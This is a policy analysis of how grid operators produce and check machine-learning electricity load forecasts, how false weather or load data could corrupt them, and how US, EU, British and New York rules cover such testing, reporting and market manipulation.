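The forecaster first compares weather forecasts for 23 places from three commercial services. If they disagree, the forecaster consults other sources, such as the National Weather Service. A daily report shows how accurate each supplier has been over the past seven days. The forecaster then compares rooftop solar forecasts from three other suppliers in the same way.

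Next the forecaster runs the load models. Some of the neural networks rely mainly on the last two days of load and weather, and others weigh the recent past evenly. Another program looks for up to five past days of the same type with similar weather, and the forecaster adjusts their loads for growth in demand and remaining differences in weather.

The forecaster then combines the models' results. Each model has a default weight, which the forecaster lowers if the model disagrees with the others or responds badly to changing weather, and raises if it has been very accurate. If the combined forecast is very different from the previous day's, the forecaster investigates why. The forecaster can also adjust the combined forecast by hand, and a colleague reviews the work every day.

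During the day, the forecaster compares the forecast with actual load and issues a new one if the gap exceeds 400 MW (2.7 percent of a 15,000 MW load) and seems likely to last. This check works whatever caused the error, but it cannot detect an error until the load departs from the forecast, when it may be too late to start the slowest plants.

### Other operators

According to NERC's paper, MISO uses linear regression for its five-minute load forecasts, which extend six hours ahead, and neural networks for forecasts up to seven days ahead. Staff watch for anomalies and can adjust a forecast by hand before MISO sends it out, and customers give feedback. Checking the weather data is especially important in summer, when an error of one degree (presumably Fahrenheit) can change the load forecast by up to 2,000 MW.

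MISO buys wind and solar forecasts from outside vendors and monitors them automatically. If a forecast is missing, unstable or poor, the software switches to another vendor. *Operationalizing Uncertainty* (Campbell, 2026) reports that these switches have in some cases avoided about 350 MW of error in the wind forecast. The software can detect missing data at once, but it can measure accuracy only when actual output is known. For a day-ahead forecast, that is after the operator has chosen which plants to run.

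PJM blends several models using preset weights and lets operators adjust the result. PJM (2023) lists eight hourly models, including four neural networks, one of them designed for sudden weather changes, and two programs that look for similar past days. PJM updates the forecast every hour and calls its dispatchers' input "key".

ERCOT, the Texas operator, uses machine learning to forecast how much energy batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will use. It also has a tool that looks for unusual price spikes in market results. The tool could draw attention to a false forecast that had already affected prices, but staff would still have to find the cause.

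AEMO, the Australian operator, uses a learned model to help decide how much reserve to hold. The model uses the weather, the time of day and year, and the current situation to estimate how uncertain conditions are, according to ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024), a brief from a network of system operators. AEMO's traditional rule, known as N-2, requires enough reserve to cover the loss of two major pieces of equipment. The model's estimate overrides the rule only when it shows more uncertainty. For example, if the rule requires 1,400 MW and the model's estimate implies 1,800 MW, AEMO holds 1,800 MW. If the model's estimate implies only 1,000 MW, AEMO still holds 1,400 MW. False inputs could therefore make AEMO pay for too much reserve, but could not lower the reserve below the level set by the rule.

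Much less is public about how European operators check their forecasts. Britain's National ESO, Ireland's EirGrid and Denmark's Energinet took part in the meeting that ISON summarized, but the brief does not name any British or European forecasting model.

### From trial to live use

Forecasters normally begin by back-testing a new model on past records, but a bad model can look accurate if some of those records are false. Running the new model beside the old one for some months is a better test, because both must forecast days not yet in the archive. Dispatchers keep using the old model in the meantime.

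Operators have published parts of this process. MISO sorts its AI projects into exploration, development and production, according to a December 2024 presentation by its representative Kruzman. ISO New England's software lets forecasters upload results from outside models, and forecasters must check that the results look reasonable. Since every model has a weight, forecasters could presumably run a new model at a weight of zero and compare it with the others.

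A model that does well in a trial may still not go into live use. At PJM, volunteers tested models that forecast how much power it would exchange with neighbouring grids. XGBoost did exceptionally well at some of the borders, and PJM planned to put it into use, but abandoned the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain the model. Only 5 percent of AI pilot projects across all industries deliver lasting value, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), which attributes most failures to organizational problems. Without maintenance, a model that did well in a trial could become inaccurate in use without anybody noticing.

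During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, ERCOT had an improved version of Itron's forecasting software that was designed to handle extreme weather better and could use any available weather model. Itron's director of forecasting told S&P Global that, as his company understood it, ERCOT had not had time to test the improvements thoroughly and so relied on other forecasts. ERCOT's backup system, from General Electric, could use only one weather provider. An ERCOT forecaster later reported that this led to larger errors than the Itron software would have produced.

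ERCOT was right to be cautious about untested software, since a faulty update can do as much damage as a false input. The weakness was in the backup. A backup needs at least two weather sources as well, and staff should test it before the season they are most likely to need it.

ISO New England has a simpler fallback, in which the forecaster can give the previous forecast a weight of 1 and every current model a weight of 0. If false data began arriving this morning, yesterday's forecast for the same hours would be free of it, but would also lack a day of weather updates.

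Once a model is in use, its accuracy can decline as demand changes. From March to May 2020, early in the pandemic, PJM's weekday peak load fell by an average of 10.4 percent, so models trained on earlier years were suddenly based on outdated weekday patterns. Alarms help only if staff have time to respond, and Walter and colleagues note that accuracy often declines gradually, which makes it hard to decide when to retrain a model or switch to a backup.

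Monitoring should also record whether forecasts are too high or too low, which the mean absolute percentage error does not show. If daily errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 percent, a seven-day average at least 2 percent too high or too low would occur by chance in fewer than one week in 100. Forecasters who see such an average should look for the cause before they retrain the model on the same data.

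### When all the models share one weather source

Blending forecasts works well when a single model goes wrong. Suppose an operator averages three models that add 280, 300 and 320 MW of load for each 1 °C rise in temperature, and a false weather forecast is 3 °C too low. The table shows the load forecasts in megawatts if the false temperature reaches no model, only model 2, or all three.

| | No model affected | Model 2 affected | All models affected |
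|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30,100 | 30,100 | 29,260 |
| Model 2 | 29,900 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| Model 3 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 29,040 |
| Average | 30,000 | 29,700 | 29,100 |
| Highest minus lowest | 200 | 1,100 | 260 |

If only model 2 uses the false temperature, the average forecast is 300 MW too low and the models clearly disagree. If all three use it, the average is 900 MW too low and the models agree almost as well as before.

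Using different kinds of model does not solve this problem. A program that looks for similar past days would choose days that were too cool, so its forecast would also be too low. Weighting the models by recent accuracy does not help either, because they may have been accurate all week with genuine data. A comparison with the previous day's forecast would show a sudden drop, but the forecaster might attribute it to the lower temperature.

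The best protection is to compare data from different weather suppliers before running the models, as ISO New England does. This would reveal a large change to one supplier's data but could miss a small one. An operator could also always run one of its models on a second supplier's data. A false temperature from the main supplier would then make the models disagree, as in the middle column of the table. If the second supplier is less accurate, the operator can give that model a low weight or use it only as a check.

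Public weather forecasts could provide another comparison. ISO New England (2026) presented a prototype that gives a range of likely loads for the next seven days. One part uses a public US ensemble, a set of weather forecasts that start from slightly different conditions, and the other two use past errors in weather and load forecasts. The prototype is meant to explain the uncertainty in the forecast, not to detect false data. But if the normal load forecast fell outside the whole range from the public ensemble, the forecaster would have good reason to check the commercial weather data. A range calculated by adding past errors to the day's own forecast would be less useful, because a false forecast would shift the range with it.

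Shared software creates a related risk. S&P Global reported that operators used Itron's software to forecast about 65 percent of peak load across the nine North American grid operators. Each operator has its own data and settings, but a fault in the software could affect several of them at once.

### What human reviewers can catch

Forecasters know things that a model may not, such as when a big factory is closed for the week. They can also recognize an absurd result, but they are much less likely to notice an error that looks plausible in unusual conditions.

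PJM made a large forecasting error during Winter Storm Elliott, with no tampering involved. At 5:45 a.m. on 23 December 2022, it forecast a load of 119,745 MW for 8 a.m. the next day. This was 8.62 percent, or more than 10,000 MW, too low, according to figures presented by the economist Sotkiewicz. PJM's several models and its staff's judgement did not prevent the error. The storm coincided with Christmas Eve, so few past days would have been similar. PJM evaluated its short-term forecasting for extreme weather before the following winter (PJM, 2024). A manipulated forecast with an error of this size might also pass review during a storm.

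Tools that explain a model's forecast could help reviewers decide which inputs to check. ERCOT describes one called SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a result. If a false temperature lowered a forecast by 900 MW, as in the first section's example, SHAP would attribute the drop to temperature, and the reviewer would know to check the temperature against another source. SHAP could not determine whether the temperature was correct.

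Staff also need to know what to do about a warning. PJM used anomaly detection to look for unusual bids in a market where companies buy protection against congestion costs. The software could show that a bid was unusual, but not whether anyone meant harm. Nobody was assigned to watch the results continuously, and PJM had no set procedure for responding to them. In another project, software showed unusual loads as a storm crossed an area but gave operators no guidance on what to do, and PJM ended the project.

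A forecasting alarm would have the same problem unless the operator had already assigned somebody to respond. Without needing proof of an attack, that person could compare the weather data with another supplier's, check recent load readings, and return to the previous forecast if the data remained doubtful.

Reviewers may lose some of their skill as they rely more on models. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a report from CIGRE, the international association of power engineers, warns that less human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect operations. The report is based partly on a survey of 109 people in 26 countries, 58 of them from system operators. Regularly making a simple forecast without the model would help reviewers keep a sense of what is plausible.

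Human adjustments can be wrong too. An operator that stores only the final number cannot tell whether an error came from the model or from the person who adjusted the forecast. It should store the model's original output and each adjustment separately, along with the reason for the adjustment. It could then also measure whether adjustments usually improve forecasts.

### Reconstructing a forecast afterwards

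An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, published in October, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement about AI systems in general, and load forecasting software may keep better records than newer tools. But if it also applies to a utility's forecasting software, the utility could learn that a forecast was wrong without finding out whether the data behind it had been false.

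To reconstruct a load forecast, an investigator would need the weather and load data exactly as the model received them, the time and source of each file, the model version, the weights and any manual changes. Downloading the weather data again might not help, because the supplier could have corrected it since.

These records would take little space. ISO New England's three weather services supply nine kinds of data, such as temperature and wind speed, for 23 places. If each service sends hourly values for seven days, one forecast uses about 104,000 numbers. At eight bytes per number, two daily forecasts would take about 1.7 megabytes a day, or about 0.6 gigabytes a year, so the cost of storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A utility that buys its forecasts from a vendor may not receive the inputs, so it would need to ask for them in the contract, along with the version of the model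 that produced each forecast.

Walton (2026) reported in September that New York regulators were examining how much utilities depend on AI and saw new risks to critical infrastructure in its increasing use (*New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*).

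## What regulators require of forecasting models

No binding rule in the United States, the European Union or Britain appears to require grid operators to test a machine learning load forecast against false data before using it in dispatch decisions. Operators have general duties to secure their computers, check their data and keep supply and demand in balance. These duties cover parts of a forecasting system, but mostly don't cover a false temperature that arrives from an outside weather service through the normal channel.

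### The US security standards

NERC's white paper on machine learning is only guidance, but NERC also writes mandatory reliability standards, which FERC approves. In April 2024, NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* to the Department of Energy reported over 100 standards and over 1,800 companies that keep evidence of compliance with them. The standards cover the high-voltage grid but not local distribution, and they apply equally to forecasts from neural networks and from regressions.

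NERC's security rules, the critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards, apply to a computer if its loss or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs to run reliably. A computer that only makes day-ahead forecasts would normally not be covered. For example, a false temperature that arrives at 9 a.m. and lowers the forecast for 5 p.m. the next day would not cause a shortage until 32 hours later. MISO's five-minute forecasts influence the running plants much sooner, so the system that makes them might be covered. A forecasting computer also gets much of the same protection if it shares a secured network with control-room systems.

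For the more important systems, the standards require access controls, security patches, protection against malicious software and a record of each system's configuration. At the most important control centres, staff must also try out configuration changes in a test environment before making them. The test has to show that the security controls still work, but not that the software's output is right. The recorded configuration includes the operating system, the installed software and the open network ports. If an operator uses the same software to retrain a model on a corrupted load archive, only the model's weights change, so the operator might reasonably conclude that the configuration has not changed.

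Outside suppliers are harder to regulate. CIP-012 protects real-time grid data against tampering while it travels between control centres, so it does not cover data sent by a weather company. CIP-013 requires utilities to manage security risks when they buy equipment, software and services for their more important covered systems. It binds only the utility, and it does not apply if the forecasting system is not a covered system.

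The CIP standards depend on a utility being able to identify individual devices and control who has access to them, which is hard when software runs on a vendor's shared cloud servers. Utilities have therefore mostly kept covered systems on their own premises, and NERC began a project in 2023 to write rules for cloud services. A forecasting system that the standards don't cover can already run in the cloud, with whatever security the contract provides.

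Utility Dive reported in September 2026 that Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, was working with Google to improve its load forecasts using WeatherNext 2, an AI weather model. The utility's chief financial officer said that a one-degree difference can change the power it needs by about 100 MW, and that buying emergency power could cost up to $100,000 an hour. If the utility had to buy all 100 MW, the maximum cost would be $1,000 per MWh.

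The CIP standards probably do not cover this weather feed, because Google does not operate the grid, the data does not travel between control centres, and a wrong forecast for tomorrow takes longer than 15 minutes to do harm. Santee Cooper can check the feed against another service, but the standards do not appear to require it.

### The US standards on data

NERC's operating standards address forecasting more directly. Each transmission operator must study the next day's conditions in advance, and NERC's definition of that study lists load forecasts among the inputs. Under TOP-002, the organization that balances supply and demand in an area must also have a next-day plan covering plant commitment, demand and reserve. After the Texas freeze of February 2021, NERC began requiring a method for forecasting demand, weather and reserve hour by hour for five days in periods of extreme cold. The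 standards set no accuracy target for these forecasts and leave the choice of model to the operator.

TOP-003 requires operators to write a list of the data they need. Grid companies that receive the list must supply the data on time and in the agreed form. A local utility might have to send its load forecast, but the standard does not govern how the utility makes that forecast. A commercial weather service has no duty to respond, because NERC's standards bind only the owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid.

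TOP-010 requires an operator to have criteria for judging the quality of its real-time data, a way of showing control-room staff when the quality is poor, and a procedure for fixing problems with whoever supplied the data. This covers the load readings used to correct a forecast for the next hour, but not temperature forecasts for tomorrow, because NERC defines real time as the present. Operators also choose their own criteria. Typical criteria would flag a reading that is missing, out of date or outside a set range, and the false readings in the Vanderbilt tests would probably have passed all three checks.

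Two planning standards come closer to requiring a test of a model. MOD-033 requires planners to compare their computer model of the grid with its actual behaviour at least once every 24 months. MOD-031 lets planners ask companies how their peak demand forecast compared with the previous year's actual peak, allowing for weather, and what they changed as a result. Both standards concern planning for the years ahead. A similar review of day-ahead forecasts would find models that had become inaccurate, but it could miss poisoned data if the archive used for the comparison contained the same false data.

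### Reporting an attack in the United States

Under CIP-008, companies must report an attack within one hour of identifying it if it compromised or disrupted one of their more important covered systems. They must report a failed attempt by the end of the next day. The Department of Energy form that utilities use to report emergencies has a wider scope. It requires companies to report a cyber event within one hour if it interrupts grid operations, the category used for the sPower attack, and within six hours if it could affect the adequacy or reliability of supply.

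A utility that confirmed someone had falsified its weather feed might have to report it under the six-hour rule, even if the CIP standards did not cover the feed. But the utility would first have to recognize the false data as a cyber event rather than a bad forecast, and then judge that it could have affected supply. If reserves easily covered the error, the utility could reasonably decide that it did not have to report the event. The weather company might be the only one able to see that its data had changed, and these rules do not apply to it.

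Congress passed a broader reporting law in 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. It gives companies 72 hours to report a substantial incident, but the duty starts only when an implementing rule by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes effect.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses false data more directly than any other law discussed here. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data (data poisoning), pretrained components or inputs. This would cover tampering with a foundation model before a utility downloads it. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against predefined metrics and thresholds before putting them on the market.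 A provider would struggle to show compliance with Article 15 without testing on false data, though the Act does not prescribe such a test.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act includes AI systems that serve as safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) interprets safety components narrowly, as those that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. This excludes systems that only inform, support or optimize. The draft gives AI that forecasts energy demand to optimize the grid as an example of a system that is not high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions. A tool that predicts consumption and makes recommendations is not high-risk either.

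A third example is a system that forecasts grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes, under human supervision. The European Commission acknowledges that a malfunction could mislead the operator and market participants, cause poor dispatch, affect grid stability and disrupt supply. It still places the system outside the category, citing a "lack of a direct link between the system and potential harm".

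The Act's wording also allows the opposite view. A component counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose, if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. A load forecast has no protective purpose, but its failure might endanger people. In the Swiss simulation, forecasts that were too low led to load shedding, and a power cut in a heat wave can kill people who depend on air conditioning or medical equipment.

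In July 2026, two months after the draft, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which keeps both parts of the definition and adds text that supports each side. One new paragraph excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimization, efficiency or automation. The next makes an exception to this exclusion for any AI system whose failure "would endanger health and safety".

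Whether a load forecaster fits that exception depends on how much weight a court gives to the safeguards meant to keep a wrong forecast from causing a power cut. Reserve capacity, updated schedules and human review usually prevent harm, and the draft guidelines tell assessors to consider whether a backup system would prevent it. The exception fits a forecast better if its users have little spare capacity and no second forecast. The draft's reading is the more likely one for now, since the legislators wrote in the recitals of the July regulation that they wanted to keep the category narrow. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts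 that market surveillance authorities will use them as a benchmark anyway.

The draft also limits the category to companies that a member state has identified as critical under a separate directive on the resilience of essential services. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the result a narrow gateway. Two companies could therefore run the same forecasting software but have different duties.

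A tool that checks the forecast's data could face stricter rules than the forecast itself. The draft treats AI as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as load distribution. It excludes an anomaly detector if a human operator checks what it finds and it has no direct safety function, or if it serves only cybersecurity. Brookhaven's check on load readings resembles all three examples. A vendor unsure which applies might leave the detector out of its product, which would make the forecast less safe.

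The July regulation also delayed the duties for systems listed in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The EU's reasons included late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Retraining the same neural network on another year of data would probably not count as a significant change, while replacing it with a foundation model probably would. Even if a court classified load forecasters as high-risk, many older ones could therefore stay exempt for years.

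Another amendment links the Act to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that meets the conditions in that law will automatically satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The parts on accuracy and robustness still apply.

### The EU's electricity cybersecurity code

The EU's network code on cybersecurity, Regulation (EU) 2024/1366, took effect in June 2024 and is being phased in over several years. It covers companies whose failure could disrupt electricity flows between countries. These companies must assess their cyber risks every three years and apply security controls, including controls on suppliers. The most important companies must also hold regular exercises that simulate a cyberattack.

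The code may fit forecasting better than the AI Act does. It classifies a process by the consequences of an attack on it, such as the amount of load lost, regardless of whether the software was designed to protect anything. A national operator's load forecast could qualify if a false one would cause shortages large enough to affect neighbouring countries. Even then, the operator would have to assess and control the risk, which it could do with network security, a second weather supplier and a backup forecast, without ever testing how its model responds to false data.

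The code requires companies to report a serious cyberattack within four hours of finding that it is reportable. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report after a month. As in the United States, a false forecast that staff corrected in time might not meet the reporting threshold.

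### Guidance in Britain and from CISA

Britain has no general AI law. In May 2025, its energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance called *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*. It recommends that companies assign responsibility for each AI system, assess its risks in proportion to the possible harm, manage suppliers and train staff. The guidance adds no new legal duties because Ofgem considers that existing licences and laws already make companies responsible for the results of using AI.

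The most relevant of those laws is the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. Operators of essential services must take appropriate and proportionate security measures and report within 72 hours any incident that significantly affects the continuity of the service. The regulations do not mention forecasting or machine learning. Ofgem could presumably ask a company how it protects its weather data, but the company would not break a specific rule by failing to test its forecasts against manipulated data.

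On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries issued CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They included Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. The American Hospital Association's *Agencies issue guidance integrating AI operational technology* (2025) summarizes the guidance as four principles: owners should understand the particular risks of AI; check that there is a good business case and manage the security of the data; set up governance and assurance; and build safety and security practices into the systems.

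The guidance covers testing AI before use and keeping people in charge, and it lists model drift among the risks. However, some utilities may not consider forecasting software operational technology, because it often runs on a business network and its load forecasts reach power plants through a schedule and a dispatcher. The guidance is also voluntary, so its main use for forecasting may be as a checklist for contracts and audits.

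### New York's inventory

New York has gone further than most regulators in asking utilities how they use AI. The state's Public Service Commission launched its audit of gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026, according to Walton. Utilities must file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for AI governance. They must report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

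The commission defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This definition covers load forecasts, even those made by a simple regression, so the inventory should include them. In the EU, by contrast, whether the main duties apply depends on a system's purpose and possible harm. The order lists cyberattacks, misconfiguration and brittleness among the risks, but the commission will review procedures, not the models themselves. A utility could comply by reporting truthfully that it had never tested its forecast against false data, and the commission could then use that answer to write a rule.

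FERC is NYISO's main regulator, so the order probably does not apply to NYISO's forecasts. It does apply to utilities such as Consolidated Edison that forecast their own customers' demand. In June 2025 the commission opened a separate proceeding on utility cybersecurity, which includes draft regulations, according to Hodgson Russ' *New York Public Service Commission Takes Steps to Protect Critical Energy Infrastructure*.

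### False data and market manipulation

For price forecasts, the main laws punish the person who falsifies the data. FERC's anti-manipulation rule, based on a 2005 law, prohibits fraud, false statements of important facts and deceptive practices in connection with wholesale electricity sales or transmission under FERC's authority. FERC must show that the person acted intentionally or recklessly. Another FERC rule requires companies that sell power at market prices to give accurate information to grid operators and market monitors, but excuses errors that the companies took reasonable care to prevent.

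Someone who falsified a load forecast and traded on the resulting price would probably break FERC's anti-manipulation rule. The rule might not cover an attack meant only to cause a blackout, because the attack would have no clear connection to a trade. Prosecutors would then have to rely on computer crime law. FERC also has no authority over most trading inside Texas, where the state enforces its own rules.

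The EU's counterpart is REMIT, its 2011 regulation on wholesale energy market integrity and transparency, which it strengthened in 2024. REMIT prohibits manipulation and attempted manipulation, including orders that give a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. It also prohibits spreading information that gives such a signal, if the person knew or should have known that the information was false. An order can be manipulative without proof that the trader meant to deceive. Countries must allow fines on companies of at least 15 percent of annual turnover. The suspected tampering with the Paris temperature sensor would not fall under REMIT if its only purpose was to win bets on the weather, because those bets are not wholesale energy trades.

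Since 2024, REMIT has also required companies to fully test and monitor trading systems that decide the timing, price or quantity of orders with little or no human involvement. Companies must make sure these systems are resilient, respect limits and do not send erroneous orders. The rule would cover a battery that bids automatically from a price forecast, but not a factory manager who reads the same forecast and enters bids by hand.

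Automated trading therefore has a more explicit testing requirement than the load forecasts used to run the grid, but that requirement does not mention false inputs. In Cramer's simulation, altered data led a battery to charge during the morning price peak. Such an order can meet every price and volume limit, so it could easily pass a test for erroneous orders.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Legal force | Does it cover forecasting? | Duty to test the model |
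|---|---|---|---|
| NERC security standards (CIP) | Binding | Only if an error could do harm within 15 minutes, or through a shared secured network | Tests of security controls after some changes, not of forecasts |
| NERC operating standards | Binding | Require next-day load forecasts and checks on real-time data | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems | Probably not, under the draft guidelines | Yes for high-risk systems, with measures against false data where appropriate |
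| EU electricity cybersecurity code | Binding, phased in | Possibly, if an attack could disrupt flows between countries | Risk assessment and exercises, no specific test |
| Ofgem's AI guidance | Guidance | Yes, in general terms | None |
| CISA and partners' guidance | Guidance | If the forecaster counts as part of operational technology | Testing recommended |
| New York's 2026 order | Binding on the state's utilities | Yes, but probably not NYISO's forecasts | None, only disclosure |
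| FERC's anti-manipulation rule | Binding | Prohibits fraud connected with wholesale trades | None |
| REMIT | Binding | Prohibits manipulation and covers automated trading | Yes for automated trading, without mention of false data |

### Whether forecasting needs its own rule

Those who think general duties are enough can point out that operators must balance the grid whatever causes a forecast error. NERC's balancing standards require them to keep frequency steady and to hold enough reserve to recover from the largest single loss of supply. Each operator can choose the cheapest way to meet these standards. One may add a second weather supplier, while another may hold more reserve or use a simpler model. Requiring every operator to run the same test would take away some of that choice.

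The available tests are also immature. Researchers have usually tested their own defences against attacks they chose themselves, so a rule that listed particular attacks could lead vendors to build models that withstand those and fail against others. Such a rule could also lead operators to adopt adversarial training just to pass a test, which would make their everyday forecasts less accurate to guard against an attack that nobody has publicly confirmed. And a rule that covered only AI would miss ordinary regression models, whose forecasts also get much worse when load records are corrupted.

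One argument for a specific rule is that general security rules protect a utility's own computers, but an altered weather forecast can reach the model without anyone breaking into them. The data quality rules cover only present conditions, and the CIP definition covers only systems whose compromise would cause harm within minutes. These limits make sense for substations and control systems, but together they exclude most of day-ahead forecasting.

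Operators may also test for the wrong thing if regulators let them choose the tests. A utility that had tested its detector only with random noise, which the Vanderbilt check handled well, could honestly report a good result and still have almost no protection against deliberate changes. Operators also have less incentive to spend money on checks because customers bear most of the consequences of a bad forecast, through uplift charges or power cuts.

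The reporting rules do not cover most falsified forecasts, so a regulator that waits for reported attacks before writing a rule could wait a long time, even if attacks were fairly common.

The disagreement is mostly about testing models, so a rule about the data would avoid much of it. NERC could extend its standard on real-time data quality to the weather and load data behind next-day forecasts, and operators could report any confirmed falsification, even if reserve covered the error. The rule would treat regressions and neural networks alike and would not require agreement on a list of attacks. It would cost a large operator little, since ISO New England already compares three weather services every morning, but a small utility might have to pay for a second service. The rule would not show whether a model overreacts to changes too small for such comparisons to catch, which is the weakness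 the Swiss and German tests found.
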